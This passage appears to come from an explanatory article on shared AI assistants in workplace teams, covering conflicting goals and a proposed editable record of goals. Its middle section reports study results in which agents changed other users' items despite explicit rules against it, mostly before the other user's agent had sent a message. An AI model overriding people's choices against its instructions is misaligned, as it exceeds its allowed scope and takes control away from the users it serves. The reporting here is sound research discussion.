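These accounts come from interviews, and Qadri and colleagues deliberately recruited people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the cases don't show how often it went wrong. The agent gave more than 11,000 responses, some of them very helpful. In one team it found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and a tech lead then approved the document. The company's employees both built and studied the agent, although the researchers who ran the interviews had no part in designing it.

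### When colleagues want different things

Better inference would have helped with most of those mistakes, but it can't settle which goal a shared assistant should serve. One of Qadri and colleagues' participants compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Suppose the assistant could infer with certainty that the woman's finance colleague wants a cheaper contract, the warehouse manager wants reliable deliveries and the director wants to avoid a dispute. Those inferences still wouldn't determine whose goal the team's summary should serve. The assistance games described earlier avoid this problem because they involve only one person, whose reward the robot shares.

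Going by rank is often wrong, because the director may outrank the woman and still have no say in how she prepares for her own vote. Going by who speaks most would be worse, since many people in Chen and colleagues' meetings kept their doubts to themselves.

Teams can write down who is allowed to change what, but current agents don't reliably follow such rules. *Worse Together* (October 2026) tested agents that acted for different users and shared an order. In one experiment, the researchers gave the agents house rules, including one against changing another user's items before that user's agent had sent a message. When the agents dealt with one another directly, those built on Claude Opus 5 kept to the request in 58% of cases with the rules and 44% without them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 61% and 37%. Teams with a coordinator did better in the original runs, at 88% with Opus 5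 and 75% with Sonnet 5.

Even with the rules, agents overrode another user's choices in 73% of runs with Opus 5 and 58% with Sonnet 5. More than 90% of these changes came before any message from the other user's agent. The agents did not have to infer the rule, since it was in their instructions. Software that blocks such a change until the other user agrees would probably protect people better than an instruction not to make it.

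### A stored record of goals

Many of the problems above arise because nobody wrote down the purpose, or because they wrote it somewhere the next person or agent didn't look. Molinaro and colleagues propose that workplaces keep goals in a lasting record that people and AI systems can both read and edit. Each goal has answers to seven questions, shown here with the supplier contract as an example:

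| Question | What the answer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The outcome, and what would count as success | A decision on renewal that the team can defend |
| Who? | Whoever is responsible for pursuing it | The woman and the others with a vote |
| Who else? | Collaborators, people affected and the audience | The warehouse, finance, the supplier |
| When? | Deadlines, duration and recurrence | Thursday |
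| Where? | The files, tools and places involved | The review, the cost annex, the team chat |
| Why? | The broader goals it serves | Reliable deliveries next year |
| How? | The steps or smaller goals that lead to it | Read the summary, compare prices, vote |

Not every goal needs all seven answers, and a blank can show the system what to ask about. The answers to "why" and "how" link goals to one another, so an assistant asked for a summary can follow the links up to the vote and the deliveries. It should retrieve only the part of the record relevant to the request. If that part substantially changes what it plans to do, it should show the person the connection it made.

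The record also shows where each goal came from. In Molinaro and colleagues' diagram, a solid outline marks goals that a person set or endorsed, and a dotted outline marks goals that are provisional or that the system inferred. Other entries show whether a goal is active, completed or abandoned, and how it has changed. If the assistant inferred from the transcript that the team wanted to renew, the woman would see that goal in a dotted box and could correct it before anyone relied on it.

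In a team, the director might endorse "renew the contract" while the warehouse manager opposes it, and a solid box would make the goal look settled. The proposal allows for a version of the record that highlights unresolved conflicts between goals. But none of the seven questions covers who may change a goal or settle a conflict, and the person responsible for pursuing a goal is often not the one who decides it.

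Molinaro and colleagues cite evidence that people reach more of their goals when they monitor their progress, that reflecting on goals makes workers more productive, and that starting from objectives helps people think of better options for important decisions. This is good support for stating goals and returning to them. But they haven't tested the record themselves, and the evidence they cite doesn't show that people would keep up a record that an AI partly writes, or that assistants would do better work with one.

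The evidence from meetings isn't independent of the proposal either, because Tankelevitch and Rintel, who had already used meetings to argue for explicit goals, co-wrote both of the meeting studies above. A fair test would give some teams an assistant with access to the record and others the same assistant with access only to their files, then compare the results and count the time people spent on upkeep.

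### Upkeep, surveillance and false precision

Keeping the record of goals up to date may be the biggest practical obstacle. Many of the people Scott and colleagues interviewed didn't have time to put a goal in a meeting invitation, let alone answer seven questions about it. One manager said that when scheduling a meeting, they were mostly looking for a free slot and no longer thinking about the goals. An out-of-date record could also do more harm than an out-of-date note. The agent in Qadri and colleagues' study already trusted old notes too much, and an old goal with a solid outline would seem to deserve that trust.

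Molinaro and colleagues accept that goals quickly become obsolete and that asking people to approve every change would burden them. They want systems to balance the existing record, automatic updates from new evidence and requests for input, but they leave open how to do this. Having the system draft most updates for people to approve would make the work manageable, but people accepted inaccurate goals on Chen and colleagues' panel, which suggests that a quick approval is weak evidence that a goal is accurate. It might be better to ask for approval rarely, and only for goals that would change what the assistant does.

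Surveillance is a harder objection because it comes from the same features that make the record useful. A list of what each person is pursuing, how far they have got and what they have abandoned would help an assistant, but it would also help a manager looking for someone to blame. Even the team agent, which kept no such list, made some people feel watched. One person felt they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained about their tone, and another team moved hiring discussions to a chat that the agent couldn't see. Qadri and colleagues point out that the agent collected data much as the company's email and chat systems did. People reacted to it differently because it took part in the conversation.

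Molinaro and colleagues share this concern. They warn that a record meant to support people could end up defining and monitoring what they should pursue, and they want limits on which goals each colleague, manager and AI system can see. But the employer would usually run the software and set those limits. If workers don't trust the limits, they will leave out goals they'd rather not discuss and write down ones that look good. The record would then be less useful for supporting them, as well as unpleasant to work under.

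A neat record can also make goals look more definite than they are. A half-formed goal that a person approves gets the same solid outline as one she has held for years, because the outline shows who endorses a goal, not how sure they are of it. The links between goals are uncertain too. Sharfuddin and Breaux had GPT-4o judge whether one goal served another, and it was right for 72% of 550 pairs, compared with 56% for answering yes every time. The two researchers also had trouble with the task, and their agreement on their first 50 pairs was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 on new pairs after they wrote four rules for deciding.

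Molinaro and colleagues reply that some work, such as research, may need goals that stay deliberately provisional, and that the record should not impose structure where ambiguity is useful. That would suit the meeting about people's feelings, which could have no entry. For the supplier, the most accurate entry a week before the vote might be two rival answers to "why", each with the names of its supporters.
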